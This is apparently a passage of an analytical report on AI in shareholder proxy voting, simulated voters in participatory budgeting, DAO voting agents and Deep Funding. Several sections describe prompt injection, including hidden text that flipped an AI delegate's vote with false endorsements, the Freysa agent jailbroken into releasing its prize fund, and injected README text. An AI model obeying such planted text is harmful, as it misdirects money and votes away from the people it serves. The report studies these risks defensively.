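Wells Fargo followed JPMorgan within weeks. It dropped ISS and built an internal platform with technology from Broadridge, a firm that processes shareholder votes, according to Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen (2026), in *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* Lux and colleagues call the platform AI-driven. Wells Fargo's break with advisers may be less complete than JPMorgan's. Mondaq's *SEC And Large Banks Continue Pushback On Proxy Advisers After JPMorgan* notes that the bank may still use the advisers' research and logistical support.

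The advisers are adopting AI themselves. In September 2026 Glass Lewis and Clarity AI (2026) announced that they were combining. Glass Lewis will stop issuing its standard recommendations in 2027 and instead tailor its advice to each client. The firm employs analysts and so has an interest in defending their role, but it considers fully automated rivals unproven and expects analysts working with AI to do better.

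US regulators have put pressure on proxy advisers while encouraging the use of AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to examine the advisers' influence. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, addressed the subject in a speech on 8 January 2026, reprinted by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). He said that managers need not vote on everything, and questioned whether clients benefit when a manager's votes on non-routine matters almost always match an adviser's policy. He also recommended AI agents that would compare hundreds of company filings with a manager's stated values at almost no cost, provided that people review the output. He described AI as a tool that "enhances—not replaces—human judgment". In July he again invited managers to discuss their voting practices with SEC staff, according to Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement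 on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026).

A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) describes other measures that target the advisers: an antitrust investigation, a Labor Department notice that advisers may owe legal duties to pension savers, and laws in five states. The state laws generally require extra disclosure when an adviser recommends voting against management. Courts have temporarily blocked four of these laws, partly because they may discriminate by viewpoint.

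These measures apply to firms that sell advice, so a manager that builds its own system probably avoids most of them, though it must still vote in its clients' interests. Daly's criticism of the advisers could apply to such a system, because its recommendations can also become defaults. He observed that managers can override an adviser's default, but that overriding any default takes effort.

### A delegate that agreed with its owner

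The political scientist Andrew Hall built two small systems of this kind, tried to mislead them, and reported the results in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*.

Hall made the first delegate with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With the model's help, he wrote a summary of his views on corporate governance, such as his preference for transparency and his scepticism of concentrated power. He then gave the delegate a shareholder proposal that asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. It recommended voting no, for reasons that Hall recognised as his own. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one proposal with two possible answers, and Hall doesn't mention writing down his own vote beforehand.

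For the second system, he gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, a written version of ISS's principles and asked it to judge 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right prompt, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them.

The model agreed with ISS on at least 32 of the 35 proposals. With so few proposals, 32 matches are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 77% to 98%. Hall also seems to have adjusted the prompt on the same proposals he used to measure agreement, which would make the rate higher than on new proposals. The model's training data may have included some of ISS's recommendations, since the proposals were from recent years. Always answering yes might have scored about 70%, since ISS supported over 70% of shareholder proposals in the 2016 and 2017 seasons.

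Agreement shifted noticeably depending on whether Hall's prompt emphasised "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", although he doesn't give the size of the shift. A manager who replaces ISS with a model therefore still has to choose a set of principles. ISS publishes its policy, but clients may never see the manager's prompt.

### How a proposal's text can change the vote

Hall then added hidden text to the Microsoft proposal, which the model could read but people could not see. The text told the model to vote yes and falsely claimed that large investors and both advisers supported the proposal. The delegate changed its recommendation to yes. Grant applicants could use the same trick, and some researchers have already tried it in their papers.

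The recommendations of the model that imitated ISS were harder to change, but Hall reversed one without hiding anything. ISS had opposed a proposal to Disney's shareholders for a report on the company's diversity efforts. The model also recommended voting against the proposal until Hall added a section that called the subject a priority for institutional investors and claimed that major asset managers had publicly supported such ideas. He concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal.

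These two reversals show that manipulation is possible, but Hall does not report how many attempts failed, so they do not show how often it works. He notes that advanced models often recognize hidden text as an attack and that earlier models were far more vulnerable. Anthropic has since released new models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so his results may not hold for the systems managers use now.

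Even a high resistance rate might not be enough, because an author can test many wordings in private. Suppose a model resists 99% of attempts and each new wording has an independent chance of success. An author who tries 100 wordings then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works. However, she can't test them on a manager's private system, and wordings that work on one model may fail on another.

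Hidden text is also risky for its author because it would remain in a public document, and a company that opposes a proposal has good reason to look for it. Managers can also screen it out, as grant funders can. Visible false claims are harder to filter out, and companies have more opportunity to make them than shareholders do because they write most of the material sent out before a meeting.

### Writing for the model

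Hall predicts that authors will write proposals for AI readers and test different versions on the main models. Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, already advise boards to expect AI-assisted voting. They tell boards to make their reasoning hard to misread by using consistent terms and plain explanations, which would also help human readers.

Companies and activists have long tried to win over the human advisers in similar ways. They prepare presentations and open letters for the advisers, and a company that dislikes a recommendation can file a public reply. From 2016 to 2018, companies made 107 such filings alleging errors or other problems in the advisers' work. Some companies also buy consulting from ISS, and the SEC warned in 2010 that they might do so to win the adviser's support.

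Companies can use AI to test drafts as easily as grant applicants can, but a model has no consulting business that could bias its advice. EIN Presswire's *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* predicts that campaigns will focus less on presentations and more on persuading investors which data and measures their systems should use. If so, much of the lobbying would still involve people.

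### From two advisers to a few models

Hall imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80% of proxy votes, and companies and activists study those systems instead of persuading shareholders. Torrenzano similarly suggests that JPMorgan may be making itself a new gatekeeper.

So far the market has moved the other way. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026) describes large, predictable groups of votes breaking up as the advisers lose influence and managers decide more for themselves. ISS applied about 480 custom policies in 2025. The article may overstate the change, because it also recommends hiring firms that campaign for shareholders' votes, whose services are worth more when votes are hard to predict. But the changes at JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Glass Lewis fit its account. JPMorgan's switch does not give it more votes, since it already voted its clients' shares. It would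 become a gatekeeper in Hall's sense only if other managers adopted its system.

Concentration could return in a less visible form. Ten managers might run their systems on the same language model, even if each has its own policy and its own name for the system. Their votes would differ where their policies differ, but a passage that misleads the model could affect all ten. Counting advisers or policies would not reveal this, so managers would have to disclose which model they use, as they now disclose their votes.

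### How much deliberation there is to lose

Hall's third concern is that voters will stop thinking about the issues. The 114 investors who nearly always followed an adviser were already doing little of that thinking. Many individual shareholders don't vote at all. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, notes that holders of about a quarter of Goldman Sachs's shares skipped a 2025 vote on $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives.

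Existing alternatives to AI can involve even less thought. In September 2025 the SEC approved a programme that lets individual shareholders have their votes automatically follow the board's recommendations. Because this is a fixed rule, when a shareholder disagrees with the board, even an AI agent with only a rough idea of her views would represent her better.

The loss could be greater at managers whose staff do study the difficult votes. At JPMorgan, portfolio managers can vote differently from one another, and in 2025 the firm cast split votes on 2,198 proposals, about 2% of the total. That number may fall if the portfolio managers all come to rely on the same AI summary. *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* predicts the opposite, because AI would make it easier to write a separate policy for each fund. JPMorgan publishes the figure, so its next reports will offer some evidence.

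### Hall's remedies

Hall's most practical suggestion is to have the model focus on what a proposal would require of a company and discount claims about who supports it. His Microsoft delegate might have resisted the false endorsements if its prompt had included that instruction. Ignoring all such claims would go too far, since a manager may reasonably want to know what other large investors think. It would be better to check them against a source that the proposal's author doesn't control.

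He also wants AI companies to warn users when small changes in wording reverse a recommendation. Managers can already test for this by running each proposal through the AI system several times, paraphrasing the text and slightly varying the prompt each time. They can then send any proposal with unstable results to a person. This would catch recommendations that depend on a particular phrase, but it could miss those based on a false claim, because paraphrasing can leave the claim intact.

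A wider choice of models with different political leanings would help reduce concentration, but clients also need a say in the policy a model applies. J.P. Morgan Asset Management acknowledges that it can't always reconcile its votes with individual clients' views. Some funds now let investors choose how to vote their portion of the shares. Daly supports this, but Torrenzano reports that only 8% of BlackRock's funds offer it. Lux and colleagues doubt that clients without the resources to design a policy will move away from the default.

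Hall's advice to individual voters, to watch out for manipulative text, is the least useful, because nobody can watch for text that is invisible.

Finally, he recommends treating AI as one adviser among several and not letting it vote alone. JPMorgan's guidelines are consistent with this. The firm could show that it follows this approach in practice by publishing how often its staff reject Proxy IQ's recommendations on contentious votes. It already records each case in which staff override a written guideline.

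## Simulated voters in 363 real elections

Andrew Hall's delegate gave him the answer he wanted on one shareholder proposal. In a stronger test, researchers take many people who have already voted, describe each one to a model, ask it to fill in a ballot, and compare that ballot with the one the person cast.

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024), published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026, reports 363 simulated elections with more than 50,000 simulated voters. The simulations differ in the model, the ballot format, the information about voters and the counting rule. They are based on human choices from three US presidential elections and a 2023 participatory budgeting campaign in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend 50,000 Swiss francs on local projects.

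### From a survey to a ballot

Many Aarau residents had filled in a survey before the vote. Majumdar and colleagues turned each person's answers into a profile covering age, education, district, political views, the kinds of projects the person supported and who they thought should benefit. They then gave the model a list of the projects with their costs and asked which ones a person with this profile would prefer. The US profiles came from a national election survey and included race, party, church attendance and how the person felt on seeing the American flag.

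Six language models filled in ballots: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary neural network to predict votes from the same profiles.

| | US presidential elections | Aarau survey | Aarau vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 2 candidates | 5 hypothetical projects | 33 projects |
| People simulated | 17,010 | 3,314 | 505 |
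| Ballot formats | One choice | One choice, approval, scores from 1 to 5 | One choice, approval, 10 points to distribute |
| Simulations | 21 | 207 | 135 |
| Average match with the person's own ballot | 84.5% | 28.0% | 5.7% |

Majumdar and colleagues measured how well the models matched voters by comparing pairs of options. A voter who picks three of the 33 projects prefers a chosen project to an unchosen one in 3 × 30 = 90 pairs. If the model also picks three and only one is the same, it agrees with her on 28 of those pairs, or 31%. Random picks would score about 9% on average with three choices and 3% with one. The models' 5.7% in the Aarau vote is therefore roughly what guessing would produce.

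The language models' errors may come less from their age than from the limited voter profiles. The neural network's match with individual ballots was only 1.7% higher, which suggests that the profiles didn't contain enough information to predict a choice among 33 projects. Leaving out stated preferences about projects reduced agreement the most, by 18.1%, compared with 3.5% for political interests.

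The 84.5% accuracy for US elections is less impressive than it looks, because a coin toss would get half of the votes right and the profile named the person's party. In some years the errors also favored one candidate. In 2012, the leading candidate won 55% of the human votes in the sample and 61% of GPT-3.5's simulated votes.

Models were also less consistent than people when the ballot format changed. People's choices matched across formats 97% of the time, compared with 69% to 76% for the models. Some of the human consistency was guaranteed, because the researchers derived the one-choice and approval ballots in the Aarau vote from the points people had distributed.

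### Ten voters and $100

Aarau counted its votes with the method of equal shares, which is designed to stop a majority from spending the whole budget. Suppose ten voters share $100. Six approve projects A and B, which cost $50 each, and four approve project C, which costs $40. Ties go to the project listed first.

Most cities fund projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Projects A and B have six votes each and use up the $100, so four of the ten voters get nothing.

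Equal shares instead gives each voter an equal part of the budget, and only a project's supporters can pay for it. Following the steps in *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, the count runs like this:

1. Each voter receives $10.
2. A and B tie with six votes, and A wins the tie. Its six supporters pay $8.33 each and have $1.67 left.
3. B has the same six supporters. They have only $10 left between them, so they cannot afford it.
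4. C's four supporters pay $10 each.

The method buys A and C for $90. Unlike quadratic funding, it needs no donations from voters.

Now suppose models cast the ballots and misread two of C's supporters as supporters of B. B has eight votes, so it comes first and costs each supporter $6.25. The six people who also want A have $22.50 left, and C's two remaining supporters have $20. Neither amount is enough, so the method buys only B and leaves $50 unspent.

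The basic version is known to leave money unspent. In simulations with votes from Warsaw, it spends only about 60–70% of the budget, according to *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares*. The standard remedy is to raise every voter's share a little at a time until no further project fits. In the example, a share of $15 would be enough to buy A as well, which would use up the $100, but C's four supporters would still get nothing.

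Funding by vote count would have funded A and B with or without this mistake. But if the models made the opposite mistake and misread two of B's supporters as supporters of C, the vote count would switch from A and B to A and C, while equal shares would still fund A and C.

### Why the results in Aarau held up

The simulated voters reproduced the human election results much more closely than the human ballots. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, which is also proportional, the winning projects matched by 69.9% on average, 31.6% higher than when projects were funded by vote count.

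Part of that lead arises because equal shares funds more projects, and two long lists overlap more easily than two short ones. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) reports that equal shares funded 17 projects in Aarau, while a vote count would have funded seven. When Majumdar and colleagues cut the equal-shares list to the same length, its lead fell to 22.8%.

Cost probably explains much of the rest. Under the basic version of equal shares, a 500-franc project in Aarau needed the shares of 1% of voters, while the 25,000-franc water playground needed the shares of half. Cheap projects can therefore win with almost any set of ballots, including badly predicted ones. Majumdar and colleagues give a similar explanation. When they removed 80% of the human voters at random and added no AI, equal shares still funded about 83% of the original winners. So a 70% match reflects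 the rule and the project costs more than how well the models predicted the votes.

Other research also finds equal shares stable. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, had 1,800 people vote in four controlled elections. Funding by vote count was very sensitive to the ballot format and turnout, while equal shares gave much the same results even when most people didn't vote. But *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023) notes that under equal shares, a single extra approval can change who pays for a project, which can then affect whether supporters of other projects can afford them. The paper found many very robust results and some fragile ones, and suggests checking each election's results for robustness.

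The ten-voter example is one of the fragile cases. C costs 40% of the budget and has the support of exactly 40% of the voters, so it loses its funding if it loses one supporter. Both mistakes also affect the same small group and shift votes in the same direction. Equal shares handles errors well when there are many cheap projects with more support than they need and the errors are scattered, but it protects a minority poorly when the minority wants one expensive project and the models tend to mistake its members for the majority. A vote count is safe from errors when the last funded project has a wide lead over the next one, but that may only mean the minority was going to lose anyway.

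### Standing in for people who stay away

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether models could replace missing voters. They took 252 people who had voted in Aarau and answered surveys before and after the vote. They identified three groups who seemed likely to abstain in other elections: 126 people with low engagement, 115 with weak digital skills and 106 with little trust in institutions. They removed some of these people's ballots, saw how the result changed, and then added ballots filled in by a model.

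They measured how much of the damage the model repaired:

recovery = (match with AI ballots − match without them) / (1 − match without them)

If removing voters lowers the match with the full result to 80%, and AI ballots raise it to 90%, the recovery is 10 of the 20 lost percentage points, or 50%.

AI ballots helped more when cast for likely abstainers than for voters chosen at random. Under equal shares, AI ballots for up to three-quarters of the low-engagement group recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than those for random voters. The advantage was about 40% for people with weak digital skills and 25% for those with little trust. AI ballots for people with an active profile were not significantly better than those for random voters. Proportional rules recovered on average 7.5% more than a vote count.

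These percentages are based on very few projects. With GPT-3.5 and equal shares, the AI ballots corrected the result for two or three projects in each group. In the Aarau survey, which had five hypothetical projects, equal shares already gave the right result without AI ballots.

The "abstainers" had also all voted, because the researchers needed real ballots for comparison, and they had answered two surveys. Real abstainers will often ignore surveys too, and a model would then have to guess their preferences from their age and district.

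### Earlier results from Zurich

An earlier experiment, *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), found problems that a match rate can miss. It asked GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 to vote on the same list of 24 possible projects in Zurich that 180 university students had voted on.

Changing how the projects were listed changed the results. Reversing their order reshuffled LLaMA-2's ranking. This affected GPT-4 less, but reversing the projects' ID numbers while keeping the order the same moved some of GPT-4's least popular projects up. Neither model simply chose whatever came first. Each ballot came with a convincing explanation, so the problem was visible only in the totals. The student data could not show whether people would have reacted the same way.

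Project order seems to have mattered less in the Aarau simulations. Majumdar and colleagues tried several orders, and most choices stayed the same, although Llama 3 8B picked two more projects on average when they were listed in the original order.

The models' votes were also too alike. Students approved anywhere from two projects to all 24, while GPT-4 mostly approved about five. Without information about individual students, GPT-4 strongly favoured cycling projects and gave a free bicycle repair workshop more than five times as many votes as the students did. Raising GPT-4's randomness setting made its ballots more varied, and they matched the students' overall ranking only slightly less well, but this variety comes from chance and doesn't reflect real differences between people.

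Adding each student's district and interests raised the correlation between GPT-4's ranking and the students' from 0.39 to 0.54. But GPT-4 then relied too heavily on these details, giving a larger share of its votes than the students did to projects in their own district and favourite category. The students gave those projects only about half of their votes, perhaps because they also cared about other people's needs. A profile that lists a preference for transport doesn't show when the same student would vote for a music studio across town.

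These models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but a newer model could still turn an incomplete profile into a caricature.

### DAO-AI and the winning side

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that didn't represent anyone in particular. The agent used GPT-4o mini to vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap, Aave and Arbitrum. For each proposal, it collected the text, the forum discussion, the pattern of votes so far and data about similar past proposals. It then chose the option it predicted would most help the organisation's long-term growth.

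The agent agreed with the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. Capponi and colleagues conclude that it could substitute for an average voter.

The human figure is an average over voters who had taken part at least five times, while the agent's is an average over proposals. Capponi and colleagues also report human agreement for each type of proposal. Those figures imply human agreement of about 88% if every proposal counts equally, which removes most of the agent's lead.

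Most of the votes were also easy to predict. The winning side had 94% of the voting power on average. On 2,553 two-option proposals that called for a change, the agent agreed with the result 99% of the time, but always backing the proposal might do about as well. On the 156 proposals where the winning side had at most 60% of the voting power, agreement fell to 54%. Among those with two options, it was 58%, and the difference from 50% could be due to chance.

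The agent could see votes that people had already cast, but this explains little of its success, because it still matched 91.7% of results when it had to decide before voting began.

Agreement with the winning side is a poor measure of judgement. If a few large holders push through a bad proposal, an agent with good judgement should disagree with the result. On the close proposals, the agent's choice matched 67% of individual voters but only 45% of the voting power, so some of the votes counted as errors may have sided with most voters against the largest holders.

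Capponi and colleagues tried to test judgement more directly by checking whether prices rose after the decisions. For the 2,553 proposals for a change, the token's price rose after 45.9% of the options the agent backed and 45.7% of those the DAOs adopted. The two figures were bound to be close because the agent and the DAOs nearly always chose the same option. The agent's judgement would show in the 250 or so proposals where it disagreed with the result, but nobody can observe how the price would have moved if the agent's option had won.

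### Predicting a vote and representing a voter

Even a perfect prediction of someone's vote would not give anyone the right to cast it, just as a pollster who forecasts a district's result exactly has no right to fill in its ballots. Event Horizon's agents in the Arbitrum DAO at least voted on behalf of people who had signed up and could overrule them.

In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) removed the votes from 24 participatory budgeting datasets and had models divide the money using only project details and the voters' age, sex and education. In *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2026) object that a city could use such a tool to hold an election without asking anyone to vote. They instead use past votes to predict which proposals will be popular. This helps a city decide which proposals to examine first, and residents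 still make the final choice.

Majumdar and colleagues have in mind people who want to take part but find it difficult, and do not recommend replacing people who choose to abstain. But their three groups do not separate the two, and the only reliable way to tell them apart is to ask. Someone with little trust in the city council may have stayed away on purpose, and an AI ballot cast for her could then count as support for a playground when she meant to protest.

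People also change their minds. Suppose a resident writes in a March survey that she wants more sports facilities. In May she learns that a proposed football pitch would replace the trees outside her mother's flat, and she decides to vote against it. A model working from the March survey would vote for the pitch. None of these experiments measured how often this happens. An agent that shows users each vote in advance lets them correct it if they check.

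An average accuracy rate can also hide a group that the model regularly gets wrong. In the ten-voter example, the models were right about eight of the ten voters, but only two of C's four supporters. That minority lost the only project it wanted as a result. The Aarau results also varied by district. Under equal shares, AI ballots for likely abstainers in Zelgli recovered 22 percentage points more of the lost agreement than AI ballots for random voters did. In Binzenhof, they recovered slightly less.

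A city that wanted to use such agents could first ask a sample of residents from each district and age group to vote, then publish how closely the models' votes matched theirs in each group. If the models' votes for one group often reflected another group's wishes, the city could choose not to fill in the first group's missing ballots and spend the money on reaching its members instead.

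## Deep Funding: competing AI models checked by a human jury

People who apply for money have a reason to mislead an AI system that hands it out, whereas nobody had a reason to mislead the models that simulated voters in Aarau. Vitalik Buterin warned on 13 September 2025 that "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever such a system might read it, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to break its own rules.

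In November 2024 the makers of Freysa, an AI agent, put it in charge of a prize fund and let anyone pay to send it messages. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, reports that 195 people sent 482 messages, and that the price of a message had reached $444.36 by the end. One message got the agent to hand over the whole fund, worth about $47,000 according to the OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024). The other 481 failed, so a success rate of 0.2% was enough to empty the fund. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but grant applicants can practise on a similar model without paying hundreds of dollars per attempt.

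### Four tests of neutrality

Buterin would object to putting a single model in charge even if nobody could trick it. In his essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025), he argues that a language model fails all four of his tests of credible neutrality, the quality that lets people accept a mechanism's results without trusting whoever runs it. A mechanism passes if it has no favoured people or outcomes written into it, it is open so that anyone can verify its results, it is simple, and its operators rarely change it.

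Training gives models preferences about people. The twelve models that chose among candidates for United Nations posts favoured some regions without being asked to. A committee is no more impartial, because its members have friends and rivals.

Outsiders can't inspect a commercial model, but a fund could use a downloadable one, publish the prompt and let applicants rerun the decision, which is impossible with a committee meeting. Applicants could then confirm that the fund had run the model as promised, though they still wouldn't know why it ranked one project above another. Openness also gives attackers an exact copy of the model to practise on. Freysa's players could read its prompt and source code.

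The rule "run this model on this prompt" is about as short as "seven members vote and the majority wins". In both cases the complexity is in the judge, and a model with billions of parameters is plainly not simple. A fund could keep the same model for ten years, but it would also keep that model's known weaknesses. In practice it would upgrade the model, much as committees replace their members.

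A typical committee therefore fails at least two of the tests, and the argument is an objection to any single judge, human or AI. Buterin instead proposes a simple set of rules under which many AI models compete and humans decide which to trust.

### How Deep Funding works

Buterin (2024), in *From prediction markets to info finance*, calls this approach distilled human judgement. A fund applies a slow, trusted procedure, such as a jury, to a small sample of cases. It then rewards the cheap predictors that come closest to the jury's answers and uses them for the remaining cases. This resembles futarchy, except that a jury's opinion, rather than a measured result, settles the bets.

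Deep Funding applies the idea to open-source software, whose code anyone can use and modify. Most such programs rely on others, called dependencies, whose authors may get no money when the better-known program receives a grant. A committee could compare 40 well-known projects, but it could hardly compare thousands of obscure ones. *Distilled Human Judgment*, an appeal for entrants, describes a map of about 4,300 projects important to Ethereum, and Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement* sets a goal of 15,000 weights. The basic method has five steps:

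1. The organisers map which projects depend on which.
2. Anyone can submit a full list of weights, usually made with an AI model. A weight is a project's share of the credit, and the weights add up to 100%.
3. Jurors compare a few pairs of projects. For each pair, they say which project is more valuable and how many times more.
4. The organisers score every list against the jurors' answers.
5. The list that fits best, or the best-fitting mix of lists, divides the money among all the projects, including those that no juror saw.

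If a juror says that project B deserves *m* times as much as project A, the penalty for a list is

(ln(*w*_B / *w*_A) − ln *m*)²

where *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights in the list. Suppose the juror says four times, and a list gives B 20% and A 10%. The penalty is (ln 2 − ln 4)², or about 0.48. A list that gave both projects the same share would incur 1.92, and one that gave A twice as much as B would incur 4.32. Because the formula compares logarithms, a ratio twice as large as the juror's costs the same as one half as large.

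A mix can do better than any single list. Suppose a second list gives B 40% and A 5%, a ratio of eight, so its penalty is also 0.48. Averaging the two lists gives B 30% and A 7.5%, a ratio of exactly four, and the penalty falls to zero. A computer can search for the mix with the lowest total penalty over all the jurors' answers and reward each list according to its share in that mix. A copy of someone else's list doesn't improve the fit.

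The money then passes down the map. Suppose a fund has $350,000, and go-ethereum, a program that runs the Ethereum network, has a weight of 10%. It receives $35,000. Jurors or models also estimate its originality, the share of its value that comes from its own work. If that is 80%, go-ethereum keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. A dependency that deserves 30% of the credit for that remaining share gets $2,100.

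This design gives some protection against the attack Buterin described. If a project hides "gimme all the money" in its documentation and fools one model, that model's list will differ from the judgment of any juror who examines the project, and a list from a model that wasn't fooled should score better. The protection fails if the same text fools every model or if no juror examines the project.

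### The rounds so far

Buterin funded the pilot, which began in the winter of 2024–25. Gitcoin's *deep funding visual guide* lists a planned $170,000 for software projects, $40,000 for the models that best matched the jury and $40,000 for interesting open-source entries. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* describes a contest that closed in June 2025, with $30,000 for builders and another $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design.

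Gitcoin also tested whether models could predict an ordinary grant round. Data scientists had 36 hours to forecast how its 23rd round, GG23, would divide $1.5 million. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that the best of 11 entries, by David Gasquez, had an error score of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, and repeating each project's share from an earlier round might have beaten it too. One reader replied that he had seen no demand from funders for simulated rounds.

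The organisers first used the full Deep Funding method to divide money in late 2025. They then changed it for GG24, the next Gitcoin round, as they explain in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*.

| | Trial, late 2025 | GG24 round |
|---|---|---|
| Projects, not counting dependencies | 45 | 98 |
| People judging | about 45 | about 50 |
| Judgements | about 700 | about 500 at the time of the report |
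| What divides the money | the winning model | prices in a betting market |
| Money traded | over $10,000, in a parallel market | about $1,500 at the time of the report |

The trial attracted 30 entries and divided the money using a single winning model rather than the best-fitting mix of lists. Gitcoin's GG24 round has $350,000 to distribute. The organisers planned to publish the judgements, settle the bets and set the payouts after the next round, GG25.

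The winning model also helped decide which projects could take part in GG24. The 44 projects carried over from the trial entered automatically. The model picked 80 of the 201 new candidates, and the organisers removed 27 of those by hand. Jurors compare only admitted projects, so their answers can't show whether the model wrongly rejected any of the other 121.

### Jurors who disagree

kronosapiens (2025), in *deepfunding jury analysis*, examined 611 of the pilot's early judgements by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of major Ethereum projects, they chose the same one 63% of the time. With dependencies, they agreed 89% of the time, probably because those pairs often set a critical component against a minor utility. Both figures come from small samples. The first rests on 60 pairs and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 75%.

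Jurors' answers are still informative when they agree only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If each pair has a right answer and jurors make independent mistakes, each juror is right about 75% of the time, because 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63. A majority of three such jurors would be right about 85% of the time. The organisers can therefore get more accurate verdicts by asking more people about the same pair, though they would cover fewer pairs.

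Longer thinking had little visible effect on jurors' answers, so kronosapiens suggests asking them for more and faster decisions. That goes beyond the evidence, which shows how strongly jurors favoured one project over another, not whether they were right. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of building the jury's new app, Niemerg found that the best data came from sessions in which an organiser talked a project's maintainer through the questions.

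Jurors also had trouble with the question "how many times more valuable?" Their typical answer in the trial was five times, but the weights that best fitted all their answers had a typical ratio of only 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold, but disagreement among them could explain much of the gap. Two jurors comparing the same projects disagreed about which was more valuable 40% of the time, as would happen if 72% favoured one project and 28% the other. If every juror called his preferred project five times more valuable, the best-fitting ratio under the squared formula would be 5^(0.72 − 0.28), or about 2, even if no juror exaggerated.

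Extreme answers did more damage. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the organisers combined this with the other answers, Solidity received roughly 25% of all funding. Under the squared formula, a list that gave Solidity five times as much as Remix would get a penalty of about 28 for this one comparison, 58 times the penalty in the example with A and B. Competitors would therefore have had a strong incentive to fit that juror's answer.

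*Deep Funding*, a paper on the redesign by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, adopts Huber loss for the market. This formula squares small errors but penalizes large ones only in proportion to their size. With its threshold set at 1, the same comparison would add 20 times as much loss as the ordinary miss, instead of 58 times. That is better, but one careless juror can still outweigh many careful ones.

Finding jurors was harder than building software for them. Niemerg's app opened to the public in December 2025, and Buterin shared the announcement. After about three months, about 50 people had logged in and about 20 had finished the whole task. Most of the data came from people an organiser had contacted personally.

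### When AI helps the jury that judges AI

To make the work easier, the app shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project and a recommended answer. Jurors liked the summaries more than any other feature. But the recommendations could make the jury's check less independent. Niemerg based them on weights by Gasquez, who also enters the contests, and instructed the language model to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time. Jurors could give their own answers before seeing the recommendations, to avoid being swayed as MIT Solve's screeners were.

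The problem is worse for dependencies. An AI system fills in every weight before the maintainer sees the table, and the maintainer typically corrects four to seven out of perhaps 70. Maintainers reported that the system nearly always identified the three to five most important dependencies, but they had seen its weights before judging them. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas expected jurors to change few of the numbers and therefore used the filled-in weights as the strongest guide for a competition entry. A model can then score well by copying another model, and the maintainer's corrections are the only human contribution.

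Prompt injection could also reach the jury through the summaries. The system that writes them reads each project's README, an introductory file written by the project's own developers. A misleading passage there could affect the summary jurors read, even if it affected none of the competing models.

### Learning the jury's taste

Deep Funding rewards models for predicting jurors' judgments, so an entrant who learns the jurors' preferences is doing what the designers intended. This becomes a problem when those preferences are quirks. The GG24 entries described in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* gave Solidity very different shares of the credit.

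| How the entrant set the weights | Solidity's share |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-random numbers generated from project names | 1.2% |
| Jury data combined with GitHub statistics and the starting list | 4.0% |
| Five hand-weighted signals, such as adoption and role | 13.7% |
| Scores by hand, with weights concentrated on the top projects | 37% |

The gap between the lowest and highest shares would be about $125,000 out of $350,000. The entrant who submitted the 37% share started with nearly equal weights and made them steadily more unequal, because the contest score improved at every step. The starting list that all entrants received gave Solidity 2.4%.

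The pseudo-random entry openly used a placeholder instead of a real model. Its write-up was long and polished, and a committee was awarding $10,000 for the quality of write-ups. Testing against jury data would expose such an entry more reliably than a reader would.

The organisers keep some judgements secret until the end, which stops entrants from memorising votes but doesn't remove preferences that all the jurors share. Yeung and colleagues argue that if traders can't know how jurors are biased, market prices will approach a project's true value and filter out the jury's errors, so they suggest hiding jurors' identities. But 628 rows of past judgements are now public, and entrants use them to learn what Ethereum experts tend to favour. If the next jury comes from the same community, a trader can profit by predicting its biases.

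The available data are also thin. One entrant found direct jury comparisons for only 43 of the 98 projects and had to estimate the other 55 from similar ones. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Gasquez expected noisy results from his own entry for the same reason. Another entrant in that thread reported that jurors tended to give slightly lower weights to projects that many others depend on. The correlation of −0.13 is too weak to distinguish from no relationship, but it suggests that counting dependents is a poor substitute for asking the jury.

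### Fraud that the sample misses

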